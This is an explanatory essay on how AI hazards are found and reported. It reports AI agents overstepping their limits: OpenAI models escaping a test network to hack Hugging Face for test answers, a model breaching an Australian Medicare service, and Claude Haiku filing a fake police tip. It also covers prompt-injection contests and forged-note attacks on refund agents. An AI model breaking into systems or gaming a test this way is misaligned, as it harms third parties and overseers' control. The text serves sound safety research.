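# Decentralised discovery of AI risks and the role of private assessors and insurers

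## What is an AI hazard, and who looks for it?

An AI hazard is a property of an artificial intelligence system, or of the way people use it, that can lead to harm. The companies that build AI models look for hazards before release. Outside researchers, testing bodies, auditors, insurers and government agencies also look for them, and users often come across them by accident. Nobody has a complete list of hazards. The same model can answer a traveller's question, sort job applications and write computer code, and it can do different damage in each role. The search is decentralised when many separate parties share it and no single authority directs it. How far the search can be shared depends on what each party can see and on which parties have a reason or the power to act on what is found.

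### The basic terms

A retailer's customer-service agent can be a language model that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds by itself. Digital Today reports a case described by Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, in which such an agent approved refunds against the company's policy.

The hazard here is that the agent can pay out money and that a well-made message can sway it. The exposure is whatever the hazard can harm, here mainly the retailer's cash. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a month, wrongly approves one in a thousand, and pays $80 each time. The expected loss is $800 a month. In a shop that sells $4,000 laptops, the expected loss from the same agent would be $40,000 a month. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development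 (OECD), makes the same point about a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if the plant stands in a densely populated area.

A flaw is narrower than a hazard. It is a specific defect that someone can write down and report, such as the agent paying any claim whose text includes a fake note from a supervisor. The retailer can fix that flaw and still have the hazard, because the agent can still pay out money and other messages may still sway it. An incident is an event in which the system causes harm, such as the agent paying $5,000 to a fraudster. If the agent approves the payment but the bank's transfer limit blocks it, the event is a near miss.

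Other writers define these terms differently, which causes confusion. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", so the blocked transfer would be a hazard and not an incident. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines a hazard as a set of conditions and uses "flaw" as the broadest term, covering problems whether or not they have already done harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ most over near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes them, while the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires that harm has occurred.

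California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sits in between. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that escaped from its developer's network and only stole data would not qualify under that clause. Older industries have been less strict about waiting for harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and that banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

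### Four hazards with little in common

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal decided a dispute over part of the price of one air ticket. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but no such policy existed. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay.

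Hiring software raises a different problem, because any harm it does would be hard to notice. In June 2026 a federal judge let most of a proposed class action against Workday, a maker of personnel software, go forward. The plaintiffs allege that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and people over 40, and used gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. Workday calls the claims false and says its technology looks only at qualifications. No court has found bias, so the case is not yet evidence of harm. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites survey figures showing that more than 80 per cent of US employers use AI somewhere in hiring. Yet few people have sued, and experts in the article suggest that many applicants never learn that software screened them.

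In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), it ran the test inside an isolated network, without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. The models found an unknown vulnerability in software that fetched code packages, used it to reach a machine with internet access, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models were responsible, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), California's lawsuit over the break-in alleges that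 700 agents took 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

In the last case, a model might give someone the knowledge they lack to make and spread a dangerous pathogen. There is no known mass-casualty attack of this kind, so beliefs about the risk rest on tests of what models can do, laboratory studies and argument.

| Hazard | Who bears the harm | How often | How visible | Can money compensate? |
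|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a fare | One customer, then the company | Probably often, in small sums | The customer notices when the claim fails | Almost fully |
| Biased hiring tool | Rejected applicants, perhaps at many employers | Potentially in every round of hiring | Hardly at all to one applicant; it appears in statistics | In part, if anyone can identify the victims |
| Agent that breaks into another system | A company that never dealt with the developer, and its users | Rarely on this scale so far | Plain to a victim with good monitoring | Clean-up costs yes, leaked secrets no |
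| Help with a biological weapon | Anyone, including people who have never used AI | No known mass-casualty case | Preparation is hidden; the outbreak is not, though AI's part in it may be | No |

Each row calls for a different kind of search. Wrong answers can be tracked by counting the complaints they cause. Finding bias requires access to thousands of decisions, since any single rejection looks ordinary. Two security teams discovered the break-in by watching their own networks. The search for the pathogen hazard can't wait for data, because the data would come from the disaster itself.

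The incentives also differ. Air Canada pays for its chatbot's mistakes, so it has a reason to correct them, whereas in the Hugging Face case, as PYMNTS observes, the company that was hacked pays for the clean-up.

Four cases are a small sample. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) catalogued 55 classes of AI threat from security lists and other sources. They concede that many of these overlap and that the number partly reflects how finely the lists divide threats. More importantly, they observe that a single loss can fit several descriptions. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an email and the refund agent follows it, different people could classify the retailer's loss as a computer intrusion, a technology error or a theft.

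### How hazards change

A list of hazards would go out of date even if it were once complete.

New model versions are the most obvious reason. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models as résumé screeners, giving each more than 24,000 matched pairs of applications to compare its treatment of Black and white candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 onwards either had no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white applicants to 0.61 in favour of Black applicants, and was no longer measurable by 2026. The study included only one model from 2023, so its evidence on earlier models is limited, and it tested bare models rather than commercial hiring products. Still, an employer who had measured the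 bias in 2023 and built in a correction for it would soon have been making the screening more biased.

A change in a model's tools or use can also create a hazard, even if the model stays the same. If the retailer's chatbot is given access to the payment system, a wrong answer can become a wrong payment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The cognitive error, such as believing a false claim, is the closest cause of the harm, but it arises from system and contextual factors, such as what the agent's builders have connected it to and what it reads. Some combinations of capabilities are much more dangerous than each capability alone. Leung and colleagues describe what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate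 with the outside. A refund agent that looks up addresses and reads customers' emails already meets the first two conditions. If it can also send emails to any address, an attacker can write in and ask for other people's data.

Sometimes the way a system is used changes without anyone deciding to change it. Digital Today also describes a beverage maker whose AI system did not recognise the company's new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, creating a surplus of hundreds of thousands of units.

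Some hazards arise because people adapt to the system. Customers who discover that a certain phrase gets a refund will tell their friends, so a failure rate of one in a thousand, measured on honest requests, is a poor guide to later failures. Attackers adapt deliberately, hiding instructions in documents, web pages and emails that an AI system will read later. One such weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, could be exploited without the victim clicking on anything. These hazards differ greatly from those of, say, a boiler, because steam does not adapt to get around the safety valve.

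### Finding, estimating, deciding, enforcing

Managing AI risk involves four separate jobs that people often treat as one: finding the hazard, estimating the risk (how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and who would suffer it), deciding whether that risk is acceptable, and enforcing that decision.

Estimating and deciding are the easiest pair to confuse, because both can look like arithmetic. A formula that Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, apply to AI investments helps to pull them apart:

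RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the value of a project after allowing for risk, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (how widely results may scatter), and λ is the decision-maker's aversion to risk. Suppose the refund agent should save its owner $100,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $60,000. A retailer with λ = 0.5 values the project at $70,000 and goes ahead. A retailer with λ = 2 values it at minus $20,000 and declines. The two agree on every estimate and differ only in λ, which no test of the agent could settle. As Tomei and colleagues point out, E(X) counts the firm's own returns, so the formula also leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately includes it.

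Deciding can also mean weighing one hazard against another. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff had to run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines instead. Stricter safeguards would lower the risk of misuse but make defence harder, so someone has to decide how to balance the two.

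The main parties divide the four jobs roughly as follows.

- Developers do all four for their own models: they test them, estimate the risks, decide on release and can withdraw a model. Deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, do the same for their own use of it, down to setting the refund limit.
- Outside researchers and users find hazards and flaws, and can rarely compel anyone to respond.
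- Evaluators test what a model can do or tends to do, which covers finding and a good part of estimating.
- Auditors check a company's claims and practices against evidence and a stated standard. They find gaps, but someone else has usually drawn the line.
- Standards bodies write down methods and minimum practices. These bind nobody until a law, a contract or a customer requires them.
- Insurers estimate risk in order to price it, decide which risks they will carry, and enforce their conditions by charging more or refusing cover.
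- Public authorities can investigate, set limits that bind everyone, and enforce them with fines and court orders.

Several organisations handled different parts of the response to the break-in. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its servers, and OpenAI's security team noticed the activity from its own side. OpenAI brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved, but itself decided which controls to tighten. In November, California's attorney general asked a court to order changes and to make the company give up profits from the practices in question, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

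Finding hazards can therefore be decentralised even when deciding what to do about them is not. A thousand customers may report that the refund agent accepts fake supervisor notes as real, while one manager decides whether to switch it off. Similarly, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a public body sets the duty, and each developer that signs must identify, assess and mitigate systemic risks itself. The reverse also occurs, when a single evaluator publishes a result and thousands of deployers each decide how to respond.

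Having more people look for AI hazards is fairly uncontroversial. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their systems, especially when people use them in unforeseen ways. It is more controversial to let many parties make their own decisions about risk when those decisions could harm someone else. For example, OpenAI chose to run its hacking test with the filters off, and Hugging Face, whose servers were exposed to the result, had no say in it. Even Tomei and colleagues, who favour market mechanisms, do not claim that market forces alone can protect society's interests.

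## Why might many searchers find hazards that one authority misses?

Two arguments that predate modern AI favour having many people search for hazards. The first is that knowledge about hazards is spread among many people, who could never pass all of it to a central office. The second is that people who search in different ways miss different hazards.

### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

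The argument about knowledge comes from Friedrich Hayek (1945), who asked in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* who should plan an economy when the relevant facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in many people's heads. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best command of the scientific facts. But other facts concern the circumstances of a time and place, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is sailing half empty. A central office cannot gather these as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter.

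Anyone in the beverage maker's warehouse could have seen that the holiday labels had changed, but a national testing body would have had no reason to ask about them. Similarly, a clerk who handles returns knows what a real supervisor's note looks like and may be the first to notice that the refund agent accepts fakes.

Hayek's solution of letting prices spread information applies less well to AI risks than his account of the problem, that knowledge is dispersed among many people. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why. No price rises when a chatbot starts accepting forged notes, so the clerk has to tell someone, who has to tell everyone else running the same model. An insurance premium could spread some of this information, but only after the insurer has learned of the problem.

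In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek went further and described competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused, just as a race is worth holding only if nobody knows who will win. He accepted that the merits of competition therefore cannot be tested in the cases where it is most useful. For example, we cannot work out what share of hazards competing searchers found if we don't know which hazards exist. An organiser could stage a contest with the answers known in advance, but Hayek doubted that it would be worth the cost.

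### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose that 40 people search an AI system independently, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of finding any given hazard. The probability that all of them miss it is

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

so the group finds about 87 per cent of the hazards, although each member finds only one in twenty.

Now suppose that half of all hazards lie where none of the 40 ever looks, perhaps because they all test in English. Each searcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any hazard in the other half. The average chance is still 5 per cent, so each person's record looks the same as before. The share of hazards that everyone misses, however, is now

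0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^40 ≈ 0.51

Changing the number of searchers and the ground they cover gives the following results.

| Searchers | What each can find | Share of hazards that all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Any hazard, with a 5% chance | 13% |
| 40 | The same half, with a 10% chance | 51% |
| 80 | The same half, with a 10% chance | 50% |
| 20 + 20 | Each group a different half, with a 10% chance | 12% |

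Doubling a crowd of 40 searchers who share a blind spot barely reduces the share of hazards they miss. If half the hazards lie in that blind spot, adding one newcomer with a 10 per cent chance of finding each of them would cut the miss rate from 51 to 46 per cent, far more than the 40 extra people would. Once a crowd has found most of the hazards its methods can detect, adding people who search differently helps more than adding people who search the same way.

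The organisers of some public *red-teaming* exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, have tried to recruit a varied group. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US pilot, run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that let any adult resident enter its online qualifying round and enrolled 457 people. It also describes a challenge in Singapore that looked for bias across nine countries and languages. Variety matters because a group of English-speaking engineers could miss an insult in Malay even if the group were ten times larger.

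### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known attempt to show that variety helps a group solve problems is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated problem solvers looking for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points. Each solver is a list of three step lengths between 1 and 20. A solver with the list (12, 4, 13) looks 12 points ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries a step of 4, then one of 13, and carries on until none of the three steps helps. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best of the 6,840 possible solvers with a team of ten chosen at random, and the random team did better. They argued that this was because the best solvers resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places.

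In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation and got the same result. Three of her ten best solvers used the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, which fits the explanation. But she rejected Hong and Page's conclusion and criticised their accompanying theorem even more harshly.

The theorem is false as stated, and Thompson gives a counterexample with four points and three solvers. Adding the assumption that no two points have the same value makes the theorem true but trivial. The theorem already assumes that each solver sometimes fails alone, that all the solvers together never fail, and that a second copy of a solver adds nothing to the first. The "team of the best" comes from a pool so large that the team consists of copies of the single best solver. A team that includes every solver does better because it never fails, while the copies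 fail whenever the best solver does.

Thompson's objection to the simulation matters more for hazard search. If diversity caused the random team's success, the most diverse teams should do best. Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity score, and every one of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about. A defender of Hong and Page could reply that the score is a poor measure of diversity, since it rates (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different. Their idea could then still be true, but the simulation would not be evidence for it. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

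This criticism does not refute the blind-spot arithmetic, which depends only on some searchers being able to find hazards that others cannot, not on random people outperforming experts. A Hong-Page team also returns a single answer, whereas hazard search keeps every find, so a member who is usually unhelpful can still contribute one discovery that nobody else would have made.

Ability still matters, since someone with no chance of finding a hazard adds nothing, however unusual their outlook. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which ability tended to matter more than diversity on hard technical problems. Working out a chain of exploits like the one that got OpenAI's models into Hugging Face is such a problem, unlike noticing that a chatbot has invented a bereavement fare.

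### What bug bounties show

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in a company's software. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, collected the dated rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. They compared the number of flaws found in each programme with the number of researchers taking part, and found that

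flaws found ∝ (researchers)^1.10

Under this relationship, a programme with twice as many researchers finds about 2.14 times as many flaws. No single researcher found most of the flaws in a programme, and each tended to stop finding new ones after a limited number. Maillart and colleagues interpret this as support for an older theory that each searcher has a particular mix of skills and habits, which exposes some flaws but few beyond those.

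The exponent is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from comparing different programmes, rather than from adding people to the same one. A large, famous product probably has more flaws as well as more people looking for them. The data also consist only of rewards, so people who searched and found nothing are probably not counted.

The results on incentives are more convincing. Within one programme, the chance of reaching a further find fell faster than the total reward grew, so by the study's measure the expected payoff at the tenth find was about a third of that at the first. Across all programmes combined, the expected payoff rose slightly. Searchers therefore had a financial reason to move between programmes, and they did. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined. In the simplest of the study's regressions, each new programme launched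 in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

If AI testing follows the same pattern, each new model will draw searchers away from older models that businesses still use. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping researchers who have already done well, and to steer attention towards major updates.

### What AI contests show

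Contests on AI systems have produced many successful attacks but much less evidence that different people find different flaws. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with a $40,000 prize pool. Its 464 participants planted instructions in emails, files and web pages, trying to make an AI agent do something harmful without mentioning this in its final reply. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent.

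The number of successful attacks rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. This could equally reflect an enormous stock of flaws or a few flaws that people exploited thousands of times. The line should have flattened if participants had been running out of new flaws, but the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed counted as a new success.

Other results suggest that many of the successes had common causes. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results, which suggests that ability matters more than the number of participants.

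The contest also fixed the harms in advance. The organisers wrote the scenarios with AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, and participants tried to cause the harm each one specified. This is a good way to find flaws within known hazards, but it gives participants no reason to look for hazards the organisers had not thought of.

How much extra searchers add also depends on how hard the task is. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a contest in which about 98 per cent of the 217 active players solved the introductory task and about 34 per cent solved the last. A second player would add almost nothing on the introductory task, but on the last task, using five independent players instead of one would cut the chance that nobody succeeds from about two in three to about one in eight.

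The best recent evidence on variety of method comes from a contest in which AI looked for flaws in ordinary software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how DARPA, the US defence research agency, had seven finalist teams search open-source programs containing 63 known vulnerabilities, most of them written by the organisers. This was close to the staged test that Hayek thought hardly worth running. The teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Some relied mainly on *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs until something breaks. Others also had language models read the code, pick out suspicious places and write inputs to attack them.

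The winner, Team Atlanta, adopted any technique that found flaws its other techniques missed. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's own account, reports that one module made most of the verified finds and that more specialised modules added useful ones. The two teams that concentrated on fuzzing alone finished sixth and seventh. The result fits the arithmetic, but seven teams are too few to prove much, and the scoring gave more points for repairing flaws than for finding them.

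Team Atlanta's example also complicates the case for many searchers, because the team supplied the variety by itself. A central authority could do the same by buying several tools and hiring people with different training, though it would find the returns clerk's knowledge harder to acquire.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Searchers can sometimes estimate how much they have missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and one of their methods is capture-recapture. Suppose that one team finds 40 hazards, a second team finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it found 30 per cent of all hazards too, then its own 30 finds imply a total of

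(40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The teams have found 58 different hazards between them, so about 42 remain.

The method assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when the teams use similar search methods. Suppose there are 100 hazards, but both teams can find only the same 50. If one team finds 40 and the other finds 30, they would share about 24, and the estimated total would be 50. The estimate would be the same if there were a thousand more hazards that neither team could find. Shared search methods therefore make the estimate too low, and the overlap between the lists makes the search look more thorough than it was.

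Good-Turing estimation needs only one pool of reports. It uses the hazards reported exactly once, on the reasoning that if one-off reports are still common, there are probably more hazards that nobody has reported yet. If 200 reports include 30 hazards that appear only once, the chance that the next report describes something new is about

30 / 200 = 15%

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds are still missing. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides the result by double the number seen twice. If 30 hazards appeared once and 15 appeared twice, the formula estimates that at least 30²/(2 × 15) = 30 remain unreported.

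*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods into software testing by treating a program's behaviours as species and each test input as a captured animal. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-decoding library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had taken 447 paths through the program exactly once each. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and by the Chao1 estimate the fuzzer had found 78 per cent of the paths it could reach. Twelve hours later, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million and the share had risen to 98 per cent, so a tester could reasonably have stopped.

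Böhme then ran a larger trial on six programs. The estimates grew more accurate as testing went on, but they were sometimes too low. Chao1 gives a lower bound, which can fall well short of the true total when some very rare behaviours are much rarer than others. For one program, the estimate at 48 hours implied roughly 9,900 paths, yet by 800 hours the fuzzer had found more than 10,800 on average. In another case, a run seemed to level off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500. A fuzzer can suddenly reach new parts of a program when it finds the right input, much as a red team can suddenly find new hazards when someone invents a new style of attack. Researchers were still examining the reliability of such estimates in 2025, for example in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*.

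Böhme's statistics apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, so however long it runs, they provide no information about hazards that only other inputs would trigger. They also count kinds of behaviour without regard to severity, so a 15 per cent chance of finding something new could mean another rude reply or a way to steal every customer's address.

AI adds a further difficulty because models get updated, while both methods assume that the thing under study stays the same. Suppose a model has 100 hazards and a first team finds 40. The developer then releases an update that removes 20 of those 40 and introduces 20 new hazards, so the total is still 100. A second team finds 30 of the hazards in the new version, but only about 6 of them are on the first team's list. The formula then gives (40 × 30)/6 = 200, which is twice the true number.

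The Good-Turing estimate fails in a different way. The 15 per cent figure is based on reports about the old model. If the update gives the model access to a payment system, the next ten reports could all describe new hazards, and nobody could predict this from the old reports. An estimate of the hazards still unfound is therefore most useful when people with different methods test one fixed version over a short period.

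### The case for central search

A developer can inspect a model's internal workings, its logs, and versions that nobody outside the developer has used. For example, no outside researcher could have run the unfiltered test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Such inside knowledge is close to the scientific knowledge that Hayek was willing to leave to experts.

Some information about threats also has to stay secret. An intelligence agency that learns which pathogen a group is trying to make cannot post the details on a bounty platform. The prompt-injection contest faced a milder version of this problem. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of the successful attacks, none of which worked on the closed models. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and shared the full set with British and American government institutes. Very few organisations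 can therefore study everything that the hundreds of participants found.

Independent searchers also duplicate one another's work. In the example with 40 people and a 5 per cent chance each, searchers find each hazard twice on average, yet the group discovers only 87 per cent of the hazards, so more than half of the finds are repeats. Hayek admitted that the cost of discovery through competition is "considerable". A central office could avoid much of this duplication by giving each searcher a different area, but it could then not use capture-recapture, which works only if the searchers overlap.

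The strongest reason for central search is that private searchers look for the flaws someone will pay them to find. Companies offer bounties for flaws they want to hear about. A rejected job applicant has little reason to run thousands of matched résumés through a hiring tool, and no customer is likely to pay for a search for biological hazards that would mostly harm strangers. A public body can pay for such work without doing all of it. DARPA chose the targets and the scoring for its contest but let the teams choose their own methods. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

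Even a well-funded central searcher, or a very large crowd, has to get its findings to the right people. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that many flaws carry over from one company's AI systems to another's, as the strategies in the prompt-injection contest did. A flaw reported to one developer may therefore remain unfixed in several other companies' models, and those companies may not hear of it unless somebody passes the report on.

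## How does a discovered flaw or incident reach someone who can act on it?

After someone finds a problem in an AI system, somebody has to reproduce it, report it to the right place and get a busy recipient to take it seriously. Someone also has to tell other companies whose systems have the same flaw, fix it, and decide when to publish the details. Findings get lost at each of these steps.

### The path of a finding

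Suppose the returns clerk notices that the refund agent accepts forged supervisor's notes. The clerk may not know which company built the model or that other shops use it, and may tell only a manager. A trained researcher would understand what the discovery meant but might worry about being sued, because a developer's terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which on a broad reading covers ordinary testing. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find flaws never report them, or tell only one of the affected developers.

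The flaw is harder to reproduce than most software flaws, because a language model can respond differently to the same message. The report should therefore include a success rate, which takes many trials to estimate well. If a forged note works in six tries out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent. With 60 successes in 100 tries, the range narrows to about 50 to 69 per cent. The clerk could hardly run 100 trials, because each one would put a forged claim through a live refund system.

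Then the finder has to decide who to tell. The retailer can lower the refund limit, the firm that built the agent can make it check notes against staff records, and the model's developer can train the model to distrust such notes. Each can reasonably think one of the others should fix the problem. Whoever receives the report must *triage* it, which means judging how urgent it is and who should handle it. The forged note could count as a security hole, a safety problem or a mistake in the retailer's instructions, and a report that fits none of a company's categories may not be assigned to anyone.

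Telling other affected companies is difficult because often nobody has a list of them. Developers build models into products without customers knowing, so even the model's maker may not be able to trace every shop that uses it. Repairing the flaw is also difficult, because filtering out the clerk's exact wording is quick but only partly works, while retraining the model takes longer and may change how it behaves elsewhere. Publishing the flaw would also usually embarrass the company that has to do it.

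### Three proposals and their uptake

The 2025 position paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, whose 34 authors included people from AI companies, universities and bug-bounty platforms, proposed three remedies.

One way to pass on a flaw is a standard flaw report, with a checklist for the people who fill it in. The report records the system, the time, what happened, how to reproduce it, which policy the flaw violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, it also records how often the bad output appears. A report on the refund agent might give the text of the forged note, 60 approvals in 100 test claims, the refund rule that the agent broke, and a tag indicating that other models may have the same weakness.

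The paper also recommends that each developer run a disclosure programme that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could report flaws anonymously and still answer questions while the company reproduced and fixed them, which an ordinary email address does not allow. The developer would publish rules of engagement, which tell testers what they may and may not do, and would promise not to take legal action against a tester without evidence that the tester broke those rules. This promise, called a *safe harbour*, binds only the company that makes it, so the retailer could still sue a researcher who tests its agent with the developer's permission.

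The last proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that carry over from one model to another. It would receive the standard reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, including training data suppliers, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

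Developers have mainly adopted parts of the second proposal. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, such as an attacker's text hijacking a user's agent. Google has run a separate reward programme for its AI products since October 2025. Both programmes exclude *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, although OpenAI runs private campaigns on some of them, such as those involving biological risks. Anthropic has paid invited researchers specifically to find jailbreaks.

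OpenAI's rules show how a triage threshold can exclude serious flaws. An agent hijack qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This spares staff from investigating flukes, but a forged note that worked one time in five would not qualify, even though an attacker who sent it to 1,000 agents would hijack about 200 of them. OpenAI can choose to reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to harm and has a clear fix. It also requires anyone who tests the risks of connecting its agents to outside tools to obey the terms of service of any third party involved, so the gap in the safe harbour remains.

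The standard form, FLARE-AI, has made less progress and was still only a proposal in 2026. In the year's two best-documented delays, the developers contacted the affected organisations themselves, and no coordination centre was involved.

### Two incidents and their delays

On 19 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into non-public parts of the service, ran commands and retrieved internal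 files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs that the company began after the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

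The other incident began on 18 July. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the site's form, posing as someone who might know about a killing listed there. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the site flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September.

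| Step | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer finds it | By 12 August (54 days) | 28 September (72 days) |
| Developer tells the affected body | 10 September (29 more days) | 7 October (9 more days) |
| Public learns of it | 24 September (14 more days) | 9 October (2 more days) |
| Total | 97 days | 83 days |

The affected bodies in Australia and Philadelphia waited 83 and 81 days to hear, but for different reasons. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was unaware of what its model had done for nearly nine-tenths of that time. OpenAI knew for at least 29 days before it emailed Services Australia. It had billions of runs to check, so it could defend a slow discovery more easily than a month's silence afterwards. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better". The Philadelphia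 police called their own two-month wait "unacceptable".

The first notice to Services Australia also appears to have been wrong. In its 10 September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The later account that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords. Early notices will often contain mistakes like this, but waiting for a perfect report would have left the vulnerability at Services Australia unfixed for longer. A sender should therefore mark early notices as provisional and correct them quickly.

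### Who could have noticed sooner?

In both cases, the developer noticed first. Services Australia apparently learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. The Philadelphia police already had the false tip in their records, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they were unaware of the incident until Anthropic told them and they went to look. No outsider could have found the tip, because the public cannot read tips sent to the police.

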